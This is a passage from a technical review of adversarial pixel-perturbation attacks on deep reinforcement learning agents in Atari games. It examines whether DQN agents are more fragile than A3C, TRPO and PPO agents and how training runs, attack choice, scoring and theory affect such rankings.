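The number of correct moves needed for each point better explains the Freeway results. A chicken that moves up 90 per cent of the time and down 10 per cent still advances at 80 per cent of full speed. If it moves up and down equally often, it makes no net progress. The game gives no points for a partial crossing, and an attack on every frame can keep the chicken from ever reaching the other side.

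When a game ends after a few mistakes, small error rates add up. If an agent has one life and makes a fatal mistake at 2 per cent of dangerous moments, it has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 of them (0.98⁵⁰). In a game with a fixed length, the same error rate might lower the score by only 2 per cent.

The A3C results at 3/255 fit this explanation, since Road Runner and Bank Heist limit the player's lives and Pong does not. The DQN results don't fit it, because agents reached the lowest score in Pong and Freeway, which have no lives. Lives may therefore matter less when an attack causes constant mistakes than when it causes occasional ones.

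DQN suffered total losses in both Pong and Freeway, although the games differ in how often the choice of move matters. In Pong, most moves make no difference while the ball is far away, whereas in Freeway, moving up is nearly always right. The rarity of important frames does not protect Pong from an attack on every frame, because the attack also covers the few that matter. Rarity should matter more when the attacker can change only a limited number of frames, as in the timed attacks that Qu and colleagues tried on Breakout.

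Freeway is also unusual because an agent can score well without looking at the traffic. The agent that scored about 22 with or without an attack may have learned to press up nearly all the time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same logic with a three-state environment in which the attacker can make any state look like any other. A policy that always chooses correctly is worth 100 without an attack and 0 with one, while a policy that tosses a coin is worth 50 in both cases.

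The ordinary Freeway agents scored 34 by reacting to the cars but 0 under attack, far below the agent that may ignore the cars. Because the ordinary agents usually prefer to move up, an attack that only tries to make them choose a different action is close to the most damaging attack possible.

The size of the decisive object fits the order of Pong and Boxing by relative loss, since Pong's ball covers only a few pixels and the boxers are large. But Road Runner also has large figures, and DQN agents scored 0 there. PGD changes the whole screen, so it doesn't need to hide or move a particular object. Object size is more likely to matter for attacks that change only a few pixels.

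More actions give the attacker more alternatives to raise above the agent's preferred one. According to Sun, Zheng and colleagues, the defended agents of Zhang and colleagues chose among 4 of the 6 actions in Pong and 6 of the 18 in the other games. If the undefended agents used the same reduced sets, as seems likely, the Pong agents had a slight advantage, yet the DQN agent there lost every point. Bank Heist and Road Runner have equally many actions, so this can't explain why A3C lost much more in Road Runner at 3/255.

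None of these features explains all the results. The clearest pattern is that a game's features matter most when the attack succeeds only some of the time. At 1/255, the attack changed the DQN agents' actions so reliably that they got the lowest score even in forgiving games.

### Whether DQN and policy-gradient agents fail in the same games

The table seems to show opposite results for Pong, with DQN losing everything at 1/255 and A3C losing nothing at 3/255. Other policy-gradient agents were much more fragile than this A3C agent. Tekgul and Marchal's PPO and A2C agents collapsed on Pong at 0.01, slightly less than 3/255, and the A2C agent of Sun, Zheng and colleagues lost more than half the possible points at just 0.0005.

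The A3C agent's network may explain the result. Oikarinen and colleagues gave it four filter layers, each followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. The DQN agent's network had no pooling. They suggest that pooling absorbs many small changes, and that A3C's more random training prepares an agent for occasional wrong moves. They did not train DQN on the A3C network, which would have tested the pooling explanation. The A3C agent always took its most probable action during the test, so random action choice can't explain the result.

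PGD may also have missed harmful perturbations. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this with a pessimistic test called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, they calculated which actions a perturbation within ε might produce, then made the agent take the least probable one. At ε = 1/255, the A3C agent scored −21 in Pong, 0.5 in Bank Heist and 0 in Road Runner. The calculation can include actions that no real perturbation would cause, so these scores may be far too low. The A3C agent's true worst case in Pong could be anywhere from a perfect win to a complete defeat.

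The results of Sun, Zheng and colleagues allow a better comparison, because their perturbations were small enough to reveal differences between the games. Under both of the attacks compared earlier, their DQN agent lost a larger share of the possible score in Pong than in Alien, even though ε was smaller in Pong. The same was true of their A2C agent, which also lost more in Pong than in Tutankham. For DQN, Pong and Tutankham are harder to rank, because the 2017 objective did more damage in Tutankham but used a perturbation nearly four times as large.

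Pong therefore seems more fragile than Alien for both types of agent. It is harder to tell whether the studies agree on Road Runner. Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agent lost more in Road Runner than in Pong or Bank Heist at every perturbation size, but constant attacks did not reduce the cumulative return in that game of the public A2C agent that Fujimoto and colleagues tested.

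## How much a ranking depends on training runs, scoring and attack strength

A3C and A2C are closely related, so their very different results on Road Runner are more likely to come from the two networks, their training code or the attacks than from the algorithms. A gap between DQN and the policy-gradient methods could have the same causes. It can be attributed to the algorithm only if it is larger than the gaps between agents trained with the same algorithm.

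### Episodes and training runs

Returns under attack vary for two reasons. A single network scores differently from one episode to the next, and separately trained networks have different averages. Write σ_episode and σ_run for the typical sizes of these two differences. If an experimenter trains R networks and plays E episodes with each, the standard error of the overall average is

√( σ_run² / R + σ_episode² / (R · E) ).

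Playing more episodes shrinks only the second term. With one network, the first term stays at σ_run² no matter how many episodes it plays. The ten episodes that Huang and colleagues used, or the 1,000 used in the later comparison of DQN and A2C, therefore show only how particular networks behave. Estimating σ_run requires at least two networks.

Junlin Wu and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik reported individual runs in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*. They continued training an already trained DQN agent on perturbed screens, three times for each recipe. The "fixed" recipe in the table below used one value of ε throughout. The "gradual" recipe raised ε by 1/255 at a time, and its results come from the best agent found during that process. Each return is an average over 20 episodes, and each return under attack is the lowest from up to four attacks.

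| Game and recipe | ε in the test | Clean returns of the three runs | Returns under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, gradual | 10/255 | 21.0, 21.0, 21.0 | −21.0, 20.4, 21.0 |
| Freeway, gradual | 10/255 | 32.8, 32.7, 32.6 | 22.0, 26.2, 0.0 |
| Bank Heist, gradual | 5/255 | 1,311, 1,153, 1,262 | 245, 3, 740 |
| Road Runner, fixed at 5/255 | 5/255 | 44,065, 39,890, 43,945 | 13,150, 20,160, 375 |
| Road Runner, gradual | 5/255 | 43,500, 49,290, 47,925 | 40,235, 39,045, 37,745 |

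The three Pong agents all played perfectly without an attack. Under attack, one lost every point and another lost none. The standard error within each run was 0.2 points or less, but the standard deviation between runs (σ_run), estimated from these three results, is about 24 points. The average over all three runs therefore has a standard error of about 14 points.

The spread is not always this wide. Runs of the gradual recipe gave similar results on Road Runner, and at 20/255 all three Pong agents scored −21. Runs differ most at perturbations where a recipe is starting to fail. A ranking of algorithms has to be measured at those perturbations too, because a larger attack brings every agent down to the lowest score.

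All three runs of each recipe started from the same trained network, so the differences between them came entirely from the extra training. Ordinary training runs also differ in their starting weights, which could make them vary more. But training on perturbed screens may be less stable than ordinary training. These agents were all defended, so their σ_run can't be assumed to apply to the agents in the 2017 ranking.

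The undefended DQN agent in the same tables is a single released network per game. Separately trained DQN agents from other papers all collapsed on Pong at ε = 0.004 or 0.01, but attacks that strong leave too little of the score to show how much the runs differ. Judging the ranking requires the spread among ordinary agents at ε of about 0.001 and below, and most of the comparisons described so far seem to rest on one network per algorithm and game.

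The size of the spread may depend on the algorithm. Wu and Vorobeychik found the same kind of training "relatively stable" with PPO. For example, three PPO agents trained at 10/255 on Fruitbot scored 23.5, 28.7 and 31.1 under attacks of the same size. But they used ProcGen games, so the steadier results could come from the games as well as from PPO.

### What three runs can show

The main results table in the same paper lists only the median of three runs for each recipe. For the gradual recipe on Pong, it lists 20.4 ± 0.2 at 10/255 and doesn't show that one of the three runs scored −21. It lists −20.6 for another gradual recipe, which trains on calculated bounds instead of computed attacks and whose three runs scored 21.0, −20.6 and −21.0. The two medians are 41 points apart, although both recipes had a best run of 21 and a worst run of −21.

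Three of these six agents survived, two from one recipe and one from the other. If the recipes were equally reliable, the first would still produce at least two of the three survivors half the time by chance.

The same reasoning applies to the 2017 experiment. Suppose DQN and A3C are equally fragile, and an experimenter trains three agents with each. Six agents can be divided into two groups of three in 20 equally likely ways, so all three DQN agents will do worse than all three A3C agents one time in 20. On Seaquest, where Huang and colleagues had only one A3C agent, three DQN agents would all do worse than it one time in four. Seeing all three DQN agents do worse than all three A3C agents in each of three games would be far stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance only one time in 8,000, provided nobody chose the games after seeing the results. Huang and colleagues do not report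 whether every DQN agent did worse than every A3C agent.

Small samples are a general problem in research on Atari agents. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting stratified bootstrap confidence intervals, score distributions and interquartile means. A stratified bootstrap redraws the runs at random within each game many times and recalculates the overall score each time. The confidence interval is the range that covers most of those results. An interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores.

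The interquartile mean is risky for measuring robustness because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. If four agents score −21, 21, 21 and 21 under attack, their interquartile mean is 21, which hides the first agent's failure. The distribution of scores over runs would show that failure.

Fujimoto and colleagues also take their default of ten "random seeds/runs" from this work. In the formula above, though, the ten seeds in their own test of A2C and PPO increased E and left R at 1.

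### Agents that withstand one step and fail under thirty

Wu and Vorobeychik attacked most of their agents in several ways, including PGD with 30 steps and a one-step attack. The one-step attack computes the gradient at a random point within ε of the real screen and then, like FGSM, moves to the edge of the permitted range. A Pong agent trained at ε = 25/255 scored the maximum 21 under the one-step attack at that size and −19.4 under PGD. When the attacker tried up to 1,000 random points per screen instead of one, the same agent scored 0.1. On Freeway, an agent trained at 10/255 scored 28.9 under the one-step attack and 0.1 under PGD.

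These agents had trained on one-step perturbations. A network can do well in such training by becoming less sensitive to changes in the screen, or its output can change shape so that the gradient points to a harmless perturbation. Suppose the agent's preferred action scores 0.2 higher than the next best. As the pixels move along the attack direction, this margin falls to −0.3 halfway and recovers to 0.1 at the full ε. FGSM jumps to the full ε and leaves the action unchanged, while an attack with small steps reaches the halfway region, where the other action scores higher. One-step training never penalises the network for errors in that region because it only tests the end point.

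A network can also have almost no gradient for an attacker to use. One of the agents trained on calculated bounds had a return of 45,320 on Road Runner both with no attack and under PGD at 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255, which suggests that PGD never changed an action that mattered. The one-step attack starts from a nearby point, where the gradient may be more useful. At 15/255 it cut the return to 11,945, and to 4,505 with many starting points. Wu and Vorobeychik attribute such cases to obfuscated gradients, which are little help to an attacker in finding a weakness that is still there. They found gradients of nearly zero almost everywhere in one Pong model of this kind.

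PGD is therefore not always the stronger attack. It is safest to run several attacks and keep the lowest return, as the 2022 paper does.

FGSM alone cannot establish a ranking, because it gives only a lower bound on how much performance each agent can lose to an attack. To show that DQN is more fragile than A3C at some ε, an experimenter also needs an upper bound on A3C's loss, which FGSM does not provide.

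The problem is probably milder for ordinary agents, because their training doesn't reward hiding gradients. A single gradient step reduced Fischer and colleagues' DQN agents to the lowest possible score on Pong. But the ranking of two undefended agents can still change with the attack. In the comparison of DQN and A2C at very small perturbations, A2C lost a larger share of its score on Road Runner than DQN did under the 2017 objective, but a smaller share under the attack that plans ahead.

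*RoAd-RL*, the 2026 benchmark of small control tasks, contains a similar reversal. It measures robustness as the area under the curve of return against ε, from 0 to 0.05, divided by the area for a run without attacks, so a score of 1 means no loss. In a task where the agent lands a spacecraft, DQN scored 0.79 under FGSM and 0.85 under PGD. SAC (soft actor-critic), which here controls the engines continuously, scored 0.97 and 0.59, so DQN looks more fragile under FGSM but SAC does under PGD. The comparison is loose because the SAC agent flew a different version of the task, and its attacker faced a Euclidean limit on the whole perturbation, while DQN's faced a separate limit on each of the eight numbers the agent observes. Still, testing with FGSM alone would not have revealed SAC's weakness.

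### Poor play that passes for robustness

*RoAd-RL* warns against reading the PPO agent's scores in the landing task as robustness. The agent scored 1.28 under FGSM and 1.43 under PGD, which would mean that it was more robust than DQN and played better when attacked. However, *RoAd-RL* describes the tested agent as operating near a random baseline, and small perturbations sometimes happen to improve such an agent's play. PPO's best average over 200 training episodes was 122.5 points, compared with 273.4 for DQN.

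The scoring adds to the effect because the measure divides by the agent's performance without attacks. When that number is small, a few extra points produce a large ratio. A relative loss would be less sensitive to this, although it would still be negative for an agent that improves.

Comparing agents of equal skill, as Dabholkar and colleagues did, removes much of this problem but not all of it. In a highway-driving task, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with each of the benchmark's defences, including two that badly hurt the SAC agent's performance by distorting its observations. An agent that always chose the same action would produce these scores. Yet PPO's best training reward was higher than DQN's, at 28.1 against 19.1. Wu and Vorobeychik left the platform game CoinRun out of their tests for a related reason: they found that one action earns a good reward whatever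 the size of the perturbation.

A simple way to check whether an agent uses the screen would be to feed it blank screens, or screens from another episode. If its return barely changes, it isn't using the screen, and its resistance to attacks on the screen is not evidence about its algorithm.

### Differences between programs

The DQN, A3C and TRPO agents of 2017 came from three separate programs. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed how much differences in code can matter for PPO and TRPO. It studied "code-level optimizations", which are additions that appear only in the software or that papers mention as minor details. These additions accounted for most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO and changed how the methods behaved. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO performed just as well in that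 study with its clipping turned off, and TRPO matched PPO once it had the same additions.

Clipping is nominally PPO's defining feature. If removing it doesn't change the reward, then a gap in robustness between a "PPO" agent and a "TRPO" agent could also come from something outside either algorithm's definition. This is an inference, since the main finding is about reward, not attacks.

Some of these details, such as observation normalisation, probably affect robustness. The same survey names it as one of three choices that explained most of the variation in a study of 250,000 agents. Some programs divide each input by its typical variation during training. If a pixel usually varies by 0.05, this turns a perturbation of 0.001 into 0.02 before it reaches the first layer. Standard Atari software generally divides all pixels by 255 instead, but a comparison that mixed the two methods would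 attack one network much harder than the other.

Mismatched pixel scales can distort a ranking. Wu and Vorobeychik built on published code from a single research group and found that its PPO program computed gradients on pixels from 0 to 255, while its DQN program used 0 to 1. They had to set the attack's step size to 95.5 for PPO and 0.375 for DQN to get the same effect.

Using one library for every algorithm, as Fujimoto and colleagues and Tekgul and Marchal did, avoids such mismatches, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents are trained equally well. The weak PPO agent in *RoAd-RL* came from the same library as the strong DQN agent, and both used the default settings.

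### The least that would support a ranking

A convincing comparison of DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO would need the following:

- At least ten training runs per algorithm and game, from different starting weights, with the result of every run published. If the experimenter discards weak agents, the rule should be fixed in advance and the report should give the number discarded.
- One program, one network and one way of processing the screen for all four algorithms, with settings tuned for each.
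- Agents saved at several stages of training, so that the comparison can match them on clean return, and a blank-screen test to exclude agents that ignore the game.
- Perturbation sizes from about 0.0001 to 0.01. For each run, the experimenter would find the smallest ε at which the relative loss reaches 0.5 and compare the algorithms on that number.
- Several attacks on the output that determines the action, including FGSM, PGD with many steps and random starts, and perturbations computed on other agents. The lowest return counts. For DQN, the attacker should also try several softmax temperatures.
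- Tests of the policy-gradient agents both with sampled actions and with the most probable action.
- An interval for the difference between algorithms that treats the training run, not the episode, as the unit.

On four games, this comes to 160 training runs. Huang and colleagues trained 60 agents, at up to two days each, so these runs would take less than three times as much total training time as theirs.

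## Why value-based and policy-gradient agents might differ

A comparison that met these conditions could show whether DQN agents are more fragile, but not why. Lin and colleagues suggested one possible reason, that stronger players are more robust. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* gave another, attributing the fragility of Q-learning agents to the loss they minimise.

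Four more possible explanations follow from the mathematics of the attack and the algorithms: the gap between an agent's two best actions, how it picks an action, the attacker's softmax, and the limits that TRPO and PPO place on each update. No Atari study appears to have tested any of them directly.

### The action gap

Write f(a) for the network's output for action a. In DQN this is the Q-value, and in a policy-gradient agent it is the number that enters the final softmax. The action gap is G = f(a*) − f(b), where a* is the preferred action and b the next best. If the network is roughly linear around the current screen, an attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε can lower the gap by at most ε times the summed absolute gradient of G. The preferred action changes when

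ε · Σ |∂G/∂xᵢ| > G.

With more than two actions, the same condition applies to each rival, and the attacker needs to satisfy it for only one of them.

In the earlier illustration, an average gradient of 0.01 per pixel and ε = 0.001 gave a shift of about 0.28. This shift turns a gap of 0.2 into −0.08, so the agent switches actions. It only reduces a gap of 0.5 to 0.22, so the action stays the same. The smallest ε that switches the action is the gap divided by the summed gradient of 282, which is about 0.0007 for the gap of 0.2 and 0.0018 for the gap of 0.5.

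DQN agents may have smaller gaps because they decide fifteen times a second, and one wrong move often only delays a reward. Suppose a reward of 1 is 20 decisions away and a wrong move delays it by one decision. With a discount of 0.99, the two Q-values are 0.818 and 0.810, a gap of 0.008. DQN is trained to match these values, so widening the gap would not reduce its training loss.

Policy-gradient training keeps raising an action's probability as long as its advantage is positive, however small. With two actions, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between their logits, and 0.99 to a gap of 4.6. The entropy bonus limits this growth but doesn't tie the gap to the difference in future reward, as it is in DQN. If this explanation is right, DQN agents should switch actions at a smaller ε than policy-gradient agents.

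A larger gap doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to attack, though. If every output of a network becomes ten times as large, the gap and its gradient both grow tenfold, and the attacker needs the same ε. A policy-gradient network could reach a gap of 4.6 just by enlarging the weights of its last layer. Testing the explanation would therefore require measuring the ratio of gap to gradient in both kinds of agent. Fischer and colleagues calculated lower bounds on the ε an attacker needs, but only for DQN agents. Lin and colleagues liken their timing measure to Farahmand's 2011 work on the action gap, but their measure compares the best action with the worst instead of the second best.

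Small gaps can also be harmless. If a gap is 0.008 because two moves are almost equally good, switching between them lowers the expected return by about 0.008. Serious mistakes happen where the true gap is large, such as when the ball reaches the paddle, and accurate Q-values would make those actions harder to change. So even if DQN agents switch actions more often, they won't necessarily lose more of their score.

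Dueling DQN, a variant of DQN, provides some indirect evidence. The Q-values in the example share a value of about 0.81 and differ by only 0.008, so small errors in the shared part could exceed the difference. A dueling network computes the value of the state once and adds a separate advantage for each action, so subtracting one Q-value from another cancels the shared part exactly. The undefended agents that Zhang and colleagues released apparently have this design, because the 2024 paper used them as the starting point for its own dueling networks. They still lost every point in Pong and Freeway at ε = 1/255, so separating the two parts evidently doesn't prevent a collapse at that perturbation size, though it might help at smaller ones.

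### Greedy and sampled actions

A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest output, while an A3C or TRPO agent may sample its action. With two actions, a sampling agent takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−G)). The table shows how often each kind of agent takes the better action before and after an attack. The first two rows use the shift of 0.28, and the third uses a much stronger attack on a nearly deterministic policy.

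| Action gap | Greedy agent | Sampling agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → −0.08 | 100% → 0% | 55% → 48% |
| 0.5 → 0.22 | 100% → 100% | 62% → 55% |
| 4.6 → −4.6 | 100% → 0% | 99% → 1% |

In the first row, the attack makes the greedy agent switch from always taking the better action to always taking the worse one, while the sampling agent's probability of taking the better action falls only from 0.55 to 0.48. In the second row, the greedy agent does better because the attack narrows the gap between the actions without changing which ranks first. Sampling therefore helps when the attack is just strong enough to reverse a narrow preference. Even without an attack, though, the sampling agent in the first row takes the worse action 45 per cent of the time.

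A fall of seven percentage points in how often an agent chooses the right action can still ruin its score. For example, a Freeway agent that moves up 55 per cent of the time and down 45 per cent would advance at 10 per cent of full speed. If an attack changed the split to 48 and 52, the chicken would drift backwards and the agent would stop scoring.

Random policies have some theoretical support. In an ordinary game, a deterministic policy can always do at least as well as a random one. Zhang and colleagues prove that under attack, some environments have a random policy that no deterministic policy can match in every state. They also prove that no single policy may be best in every state, since protecting one state can mean giving up value in another.

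The proof uses the three-state environment described earlier, where the attacker can make one state look like another that calls for a different move. An Atari attacker limited to ε = 0.001 can hardly do this, because moving the ball by even one pixel changes some inputs by far more than that. The altered screen therefore almost always calls for the same move as the original.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* adopts this observation as an assumption and proves that, if it holds, a greedy agent with exact Q-values is also the best possible agent under attack. Its defended DQN agents, which act greedily, scored 21 in Pong and about 33 in Freeway at ε = 1/255. So acting greedily doesn't by itself make an agent fragile, though it can turn a small error in the network into a completely wrong action.

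Sampling could explain part of the 2017 ranking if the A3C and TRPO agents sampled their actions. If they did, making them act greedily should reduce their advantage at small ε. Sampling can't explain the robustness of every policy-gradient agent, since the A3C agent of Oikarinen and colleagues acted greedily.

### A bound on the lost reward

Zhang and colleagues proved the bound given earlier, which limits the lost reward to α · D, where D is the largest change in action probabilities that an attack can cause in any state. With two actions, this change equals the change in the probability of either one.

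The bound is very different for greedy and sampling agents. A greedy agent's D can only be 0 or 1. For a sampling agent with two actions, D is at most a quarter of the change in the gap, because the slope of the curve 1/(1 + e^(−G)) never exceeds 1/4. A shift of 0.28 therefore gives a D of at most 0.07, which matches the fall from 0.55 to 0.48. Halving ε halves this limit, while the greedy agent's D stays at 1 until ε is too small to change any action.

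This difference comes from how the agent chooses actions, so an A3C agent that always takes its most probable action doesn't have the advantage either. The bound also can't show that DQN agents lose more in practice, since it is only an upper limit on the damage.

For sampling agents too, the limit is mostly too high to be useful. With a discount of 0.99, it is informative only when D is below about 0.01, and the sampling agent in the example has a D of 0.07.

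*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) gives two refinements of the bound. One replaces the worst state with an average over the states the agent visits when it is not under attack. For a greedy agent, that average is the share of visited screens on which the attacker can change the action, with early screens counting more because of the discount. This is a fairer measure for DQN, because one vulnerable screen no longer raises D to 1.

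The other version applies to policies that sample from a softmax. It limits the lost reward to α · c · L · ε, where c is a constant and L is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity, calculated by multiplying together a measure of each layer's weight size. Setting weights to zero can't increase L, so pruning a network after training never worsens this guarantee.

Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can be loose. In their experiments with PPO on three simulated robots, removing a moderate share of the weights often made the agent more resistant with little loss of normal reward. This result supports the idea that network sensitivity matters, but they did not test DQN or use Atari games.

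Limiting changes in the policy may not be enough either. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, the defences Zhang and colleagues built on their bound were not robust enough against stronger attacks that consider long-term reward.

### The attacker's softmax temperature

Attacking a DQN agent requires choosing a softmax temperature T, which Huang and colleagues set to 1. If this choice strongly affected the attack, it could distort the comparison with A3C and TRPO.

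For any temperature, the gradient of the attacker's loss is

∇J = (1/T) · Σ p(b) · [∇Q(b) − ∇Q(a*)].

Here p(b) is the softmax probability of action b, and the term for a* itself is zero. The probabilities of the remaining actions add up to 1 − p(a*), so taking that factor out leaves

∇J = [(1 − p(a*))/T] · Σ w(b) · [∇Q(b) − ∇Q(a*)],

where the sum now runs over the rivals only, and w(b) = p(b)/(1 − p(a*)) is each rival's share of the remaining probability.

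FGSM uses only the sign of each entry of ∇J, so the factor in front of the sum, which is positive and the same for every pixel, doesn't affect the perturbation. Temperature matters only through the weights w(b). With two actions it has no effect, because the single rival always has a weight of 1.

Suppose the preferred action has a Q-value of 2.0 and its two rivals have Q-values of 1.9 and 1.0. The rivals' weights are then 0.71 and 0.29 at T = 1, and 0.52 and 0.48 at T = 10, while at T = 0.1 the closer rival gets almost all the weight. Suppose also that brightening a pixel raises the closer rival's Q-value relative to the preferred action's at a rate of 0.01 and lowers the other rival's at a rate of 0.02. The weighted sum of these rates is 0.0013 at T = 1, so the attack brightens the pixel, but −0.0043 at T = 10, so the attack darkens it.

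Rounding can also interfere with the attack. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, p(a*) becomes exactly 1 once the gap is about 17 times the temperature, and the attack then stops pushing the preferred action down. At roughly 100 times the temperature, the other actions' probabilities become too small to store and turn into zero, so the whole gradient vanishes.

Rounding is unlikely to have affected the DQN agents of 2017. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, a gap of 17 would mean that one wrong move loses the agent 17 points of discounted reward. A policy-gradient agent could reach such a gap if training made it almost certain of an action. The attack would then fail because of rounding, and the agent would look robust, like the agents with hidden gradients described earlier. An attacker could avoid this by dividing the agent's outputs by a larger temperature before computing the gradient.

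The choice of T = 1 is therefore a poor explanation for DQN's apparent fragility. A badly chosen temperature weakens the attack, so trying several values and keeping the lowest return could only increase DQN's measured loss. The same is true of A3C and TRPO, because the attacker can rescale their outputs too.

### Rare errors that an average can hide

According to the 2024 paper on the Bellman infinity-error, an agent with exact Q-values would be robust, but trained Q-learning agents are fragile because of how training measures error. The Bellman error is the difference between the network's Q-value and its training target. DQN training minimises an average of this error over the screens and actions that come up in play, and that average can be very small even when the error is large on a few inputs.

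A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the screen is a single number between 0 and 1, and the right action's Q-value should always be 1 higher than the other action's. The network's Q-values are exact except in spikes, each 0.000001 wide and spaced 0.001 apart, where one Q-value is wrong by 2 and the preferred action flips. The spikes cover a thousandth of the line, so the average error is 0.002 and the agent chooses correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. But no point is more than 0.0005 from a spike, so an attacker with ε = 0.0005 can make the agent choose the wrong action on every screen.

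The paper proves that such cases exist however small the average error is. The proof also covers the average squared error, which the original DQN minimises, and the average of any higher finite power of the error. Only keeping the largest error over all inputs (the infinity norm) small rules out the spikes. If every Q-value's error is below 0.5, an action whose true value is 1 higher than any other's will still have the highest estimate.

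The exact Q-values are unknown, so the distance to them can't be measured during training, and the second step of the argument concerns the Bellman error instead. By a standard result, no Q-value can be wrong by more than the maximum Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times that error when γ is 0.99. A small average Bellman error doesn't guarantee that the largest error in the Q-values is small.

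The proofs show that a network with a low average error can be fragile, but not that ordinary training produces such a network. For evidence on that, the paper compares DQN agents trained with different losses. The full version of its own loss, called CAR-DQN, is based on the largest error within ε of each screen and gives extra weight to the screens where that error is greatest. The table shows returns under PGD at ε = 1/255.

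| Training loss | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the original screens | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 0 |
| Largest nearby error, all screens weighted equally | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
| Largest nearby error, extra weight on the worst screens | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,356.5 | 48,230 |
| Largest nearby error, only the worst screen in each batch | 21.0 | 31.5 | 1,288.5 | 24,540 |

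Most of the improvement appears between the first and second rows, when training starts to account for altered versions of each screen. The second loss still averages over screens, so good results in these tests don't require a maximum over the whole game. Extra weight on the worst screens helps noticeably only in Road Runner, where training on only the worst screen does more harm than good. The results support the broader claim that ordinary training leaves errors close to the screens it visits, but they are weaker evidence that the infinity norm is essential.

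The theory assumes that states with more than one best action are rare, which fits Atari poorly. In Pong, such ties are common because several of the six actions have the same effect. The argument probably still holds, because switching between equivalent actions doesn't affect the score, but the theorem would need restating to cover ties.

This does not yet explain why DQN should be more fragile than A3C or PPO. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to policy-gradient methods, and their analysis predicts that both kinds of agent share a weakness. They describe each PPO update as moving the policy towards an improved one that gives more probability to actions with a higher advantage. The loss measures the distance between the two policies, averaged over visited states. They describe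 REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, in a similar way.

Li and colleagues then prove that such an average has the same flaw. A policy can be arbitrarily close to the improved policy on average and choose correctly in nearly every state, yet still have a harmful perturbation close to every state. Limiting the largest distance again prevents this. The spikes in the example could also be errors in action probabilities.

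The theory therefore explains why both families are vulnerable but gives no reason to rank DQN below the others. To rank them, we would need to show that one kind of training leaves more of these errors, or larger ones, near ordinary screens. Li and colleagues tested their PPO version only on simulated robots and their DQN version only on Atari, so their experiments can't compare the two.

### Limits on policy updates

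TRPO and PPO restrict how much the policy changes at each update, but this does not necessarily mean that their agents' actions change less when someone alters the screen. Huang and colleagues describe TRPO's limit but do not use it to explain their results.

The two kinds of change are different. TRPO's limit applies to the average of

KL(π_old(·|s), π_new(·|s))

over the screens s that the agent visited. It compares two networks on the same screen. Resistance to an attack depends on

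KL(π(·|s), π(·|s + η)),

which compares one network's output on two screens. An update that changes nothing satisfies TRPO's limit perfectly, and a network that was highly sensitive to pixels before the update is just as sensitive afterwards. The limit also applies afresh at every update, so over the 2,000 iterations of the 2017 experiment a policy could move a long way from where it started.

PPO clips the ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s), which compares the new and old policies on the same screen. Its objective has no term that penalizes changes in the policy's output when the screen is altered. To make PPO more robust, Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on the largest divergence between the policy's output on a screen and its output on any version of that screen altered by at most ε.

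The Atari results don't favour this explanation either. A3C doesn't limit how much each update changes the policy, yet its agents also seemed more resistant than DQN agents in 2017. Fujimoto and colleagues found that public PPO agents did as badly as A2C agents under constant attack, or worse, although only PPO uses clipping to limit policy changes.

Small updates might still affect vulnerability indirectly, for example by steering training towards smoother networks. Attacking PPO agents trained with and without clipping would test this.

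### Playing strength

Lin and colleagues noted that A3C is known to outperform DQN on Atari, and they took their results to suggest that stronger agents may be more robust. They compared this with a 2016 finding by Rozsa, Günther and Boult that more accurate image classifiers tend to be harder to fool. If they are right, the agent with the higher clean return should usually lose a smaller share of its return at the same ε.

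Lin and colleagues base their argument on A3C's general reputation, not on the clean returns of the agents they attacked. That reputation doesn't hold in Pong, where the published DQN agent scored higher than the feed-forward A3C agent. Pong was also the one game where they did not find DQN more vulnerable. If their agents resembled the published ones, this exception would support their suggestion. But Huang and colleagues found DQN clearly more vulnerable in Pong in their 2017 experiment, which is evidence against the suggestion.

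Other results contradict the suggestion more directly. In Qu and colleagues' tests on Space Invaders, the A2C agent had a higher clean return than the DQN agent, but its return fell faster as the attacker changed more pixels. They concluded that good performance without attacks doesn't guarantee robustness. The public PPO agents of Fujimoto and colleagues had higher clean returns than the A2C agents in every game but did no better under constant attack, though that study's measure favours A2C.

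In the small-perturbation tests by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, the DQN and A2C agents played Alien equally well without an attack, but DQN was more fragile, so playing strength can't explain the difference in that game. On Road Runner, the DQN agent was the stronger player, yet under the attack that plans ahead it lost its whole score at a quarter of the ε at which the A2C agent still kept 8 per cent.

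Skill could make an agent more or less robust. A better player may have wider action gaps at critical moments and may recover more easily from a mistake. But it also has a higher score to lose, and that score may depend on precise reactions that a weaker player, like the strategy-game agents of Dabholkar and colleagues, never learned.

An agent's training can affect its robustness to attack far more than its skill does. In the 2024 paper, a DQN agent trained with the average error scored 43,795 on Road Runner without an attack, and one trained with the full CAR-DQN loss scored 49,500. Under a PGD attack at 1/255, the first agent scored 0 and the second scored 48,230.
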